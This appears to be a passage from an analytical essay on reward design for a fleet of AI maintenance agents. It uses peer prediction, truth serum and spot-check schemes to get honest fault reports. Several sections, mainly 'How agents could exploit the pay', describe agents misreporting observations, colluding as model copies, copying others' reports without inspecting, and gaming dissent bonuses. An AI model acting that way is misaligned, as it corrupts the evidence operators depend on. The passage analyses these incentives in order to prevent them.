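| Inspect before reading the entry and report honestly | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Always answer "valve" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the entry | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Under the second and third rules, honest inspection earns more than giving the same answer every time, but copying the entry earns even more. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved a general version of this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. If agents share a signal that takes little effort to obtain, and the rule's designer doesn't know in advance how the signals are distributed, no rule based only on reports can guarantee that honesty earns the most. Their example was students who grade essays by length or grammar instead of reading them carefully. A shared knowledge base gives every agent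 such a signal.

An agent that has read the entry may report dishonestly even if all the others are honest. After one observation that contradicts the entry, it expects another agent's honest report to support the entry 62% of the time, so it earns more under all three rules by reporting what the entry says.

In Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, each agent gives an answer and predicts what others will answer. Agents are rewarded for good predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the maintenance entry is wrong, about 70% of honest reports will contradict it, while agents who have read it will predict about 36% on average. Contrary reports will then be more common than predicted, so they will score higher. However, Gao and colleagues note that Prelec's version guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many agents. In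 a version for small groups, agents that all copy the entry and predict that everyone else will do the same get the maximum score.

The evidence from people is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers saw what each combination of answers would earn. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people with no incentive to be honest. Telling the truth took no effort, so the experiment didn't test whether the payments made people work harder.

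Agents often have more detailed evidence than the report form lets them give. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) found that reward rules that work when evidence has only two possible values generally fail when people must reduce a continuous range of evidence to two answers. A maintenance agent whose gauge reading is close to the cutoff may get a higher reward by reporting that the reading is on the other side. Asking for the raw reading would reduce that incentive, though the reward rule would need to change too.

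Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method, in which the operator scores some randomly chosen reports against a trusted evaluation and gives the rest a fixed reward. An agent's best report then doesn't depend on what other agents do. Gao and colleagues show that this method needs fewer trusted evaluations than combining spot checks with any of the peer-prediction rules they examined. A peer-grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class.

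### A payment rule for the maintenance fleet

An operator can reward the repair for accuracy alone and separately reward the agent for reporting what it observed. If every report that points to the right repair got the same reward, an agent whose observation contradicted the entry would expect a higher reward for reporting that it agreed, because the entry is still 79% likely to be right after one contrary observation. Contrary reports therefore need a larger reward when they are right.

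Before any inspection, the odds in the entry's favor are 9 to 1, so the operator can use the same ratio for the payments. The amounts below are fractions of the reward for a correct repair:

| What the agent reports | The entry is right | The entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observation agrees with the entry | 0.2 | 0 |
| Observation contradicts the entry | 0 | 1.8 |

An agent whose observation contradicts the knowledge base expects a reward of 0.37 for reporting it and 0.16 for hiding it. An agent whose observation agrees expects 0.19 for saying so and 0.08 for inventing a conflict. An agent that doesn't inspect earns 0.18 on average with either answer. One that inspects and reports honestly earns 0.25, and the gain of 0.07 exceeds the 0.05 worth of resources that inspecting uses.

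Once the operator knows the right repair for a fault, it can settle the payments for all 200 agents, because the same repair is right on every machine. If the operator learns the right repair for only one fault in five, chosen at random, the payments must be five times as large. A technician's test that is right 95% of the time is accurate enough, but the ratio should then be about 6 to 1.

The 9 to 1 ratio also works when the estimate of the entry's reliability is somewhat off, because honest reporting earns the most as long as the entry is right between about 79% and 95% of the time. In the aging example, where the right repair has a 5% chance of switching each month, the entry falls below that range after three months. Agents would then earn more by reporting a conflict whatever they saw, so the operator must update the ratio as the entry ages.

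Applying market or minority pay to the repairs themselves has a higher cost:

| What earns reward | Average wrong repairs, out of 200 | What the operator can count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs, paid equally | 20 | No overrides |
| A fixed sum shared by agents with the right repair | 33 | About 20 overrides if the entry is right, 47 if it is wrong |
| Being right when most are wrong | At least 49 | Overrides by a majority if the entry is wrong |
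| Correct repairs, plus the separate payment for reports | 20 | About 60 contrary reports if the entry is right, 140 if it is wrong |

With market pay, a third of the agents with contrary observations override. At that point, few enough agents are overriding to make up for the lower chance of being right. Minority pay keeps giving agents a reason to switch until the majority is right whichever repair is correct, which takes many more overrides. Paying for reports gives the operator better evidence than market pay without adding any wrong repairs.

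### How agents could exploit the pay

A reward for dissent itself is the easiest to exploit. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct repair and a bonus for any override, right or wrong. A bonus below 0.59 has no effect on agents with one observation. With a bonus between 0.59 and 0.91, they all follow their own observations and make 60 wrong repairs on average. With a bonus above 0.91, they always override the entry and make 180 wrong repairs.

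Rewarding agents only for being right when the majority is wrong can have a similar effect, even though it requires accuracy. If the whole fleet defers, an agent that follows the entry is never rewarded, because the majority is right whenever the entry is. An agent that overrides it is rewarded 10% of the time, whatever it observed. At the start of training, even agents whose observations support the entry would therefore learn to override it.

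Collusion is a particular danger when the agents are copies of one model. Mann and Helbing assume that each agent seeks its own reward, but a developer might train all the copies on the fleet's total. Under minority rewards, 200 agents that report honest observations would earn practically nothing, because their majority is almost never wrong. If they reported coin tosses instead, they would earn 0.25 each on average. Feedback rewards avoid this problem because more agents lose 2 than gain 2 when the group is wrong, so the fleet's total is never above zero and is highest when the group is always right.

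The separate reward for maintenance reports doesn't depend on what other agents say, so copies gain nothing by agreeing on an answer in advance. But if agents can read one another's reports, and most of the early ones contradict the entry, a later agent can file the same answer and collect 1.8 without inspecting anything. The software should therefore hide the reports until every agent has filed its own.

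If the grader takes its answer key from the knowledge base, it will always mark dissent from the entry as wrong, which undermines every rule that depends on accuracy. With the 9 to 1 payments, agents with contrary observations would do better to hide them once the grader marks more than about 51% of cases this way. The operator should base the payments on a technician's test or a reliable record of whether the machine recovered.

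### When lowering the agreement weight is enough

Agents don't need a separate reward for dissent if they already have evidence strong enough to act on, such as a test that is right 95% of the time. Removing the weight on agreement from their reward is then enough, provided that the test takes little enough effort for agents to run it and the operator grades against real outcomes.

Having software collect the evidence may also be enough. If each machine automatically sends its raw gauge reading to the operator, the fleet doesn't depend on agents choosing to inspect or report. The same is true if agents can't open the entry until they have filed an observation, as long as the operator checks that they made one. An extra reward for dissent would then add little, and it would give agents new ways to cheat.

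Lowering the agreement weight doesn't help when each agent has only one observation, which is 70% likely to be right. If gathering that evidence also takes effort or judgment, such as asking a customer another question or interpreting an unusual noise, software can't fully enforce it. Rewarding accurate reports is most useful in these cases.
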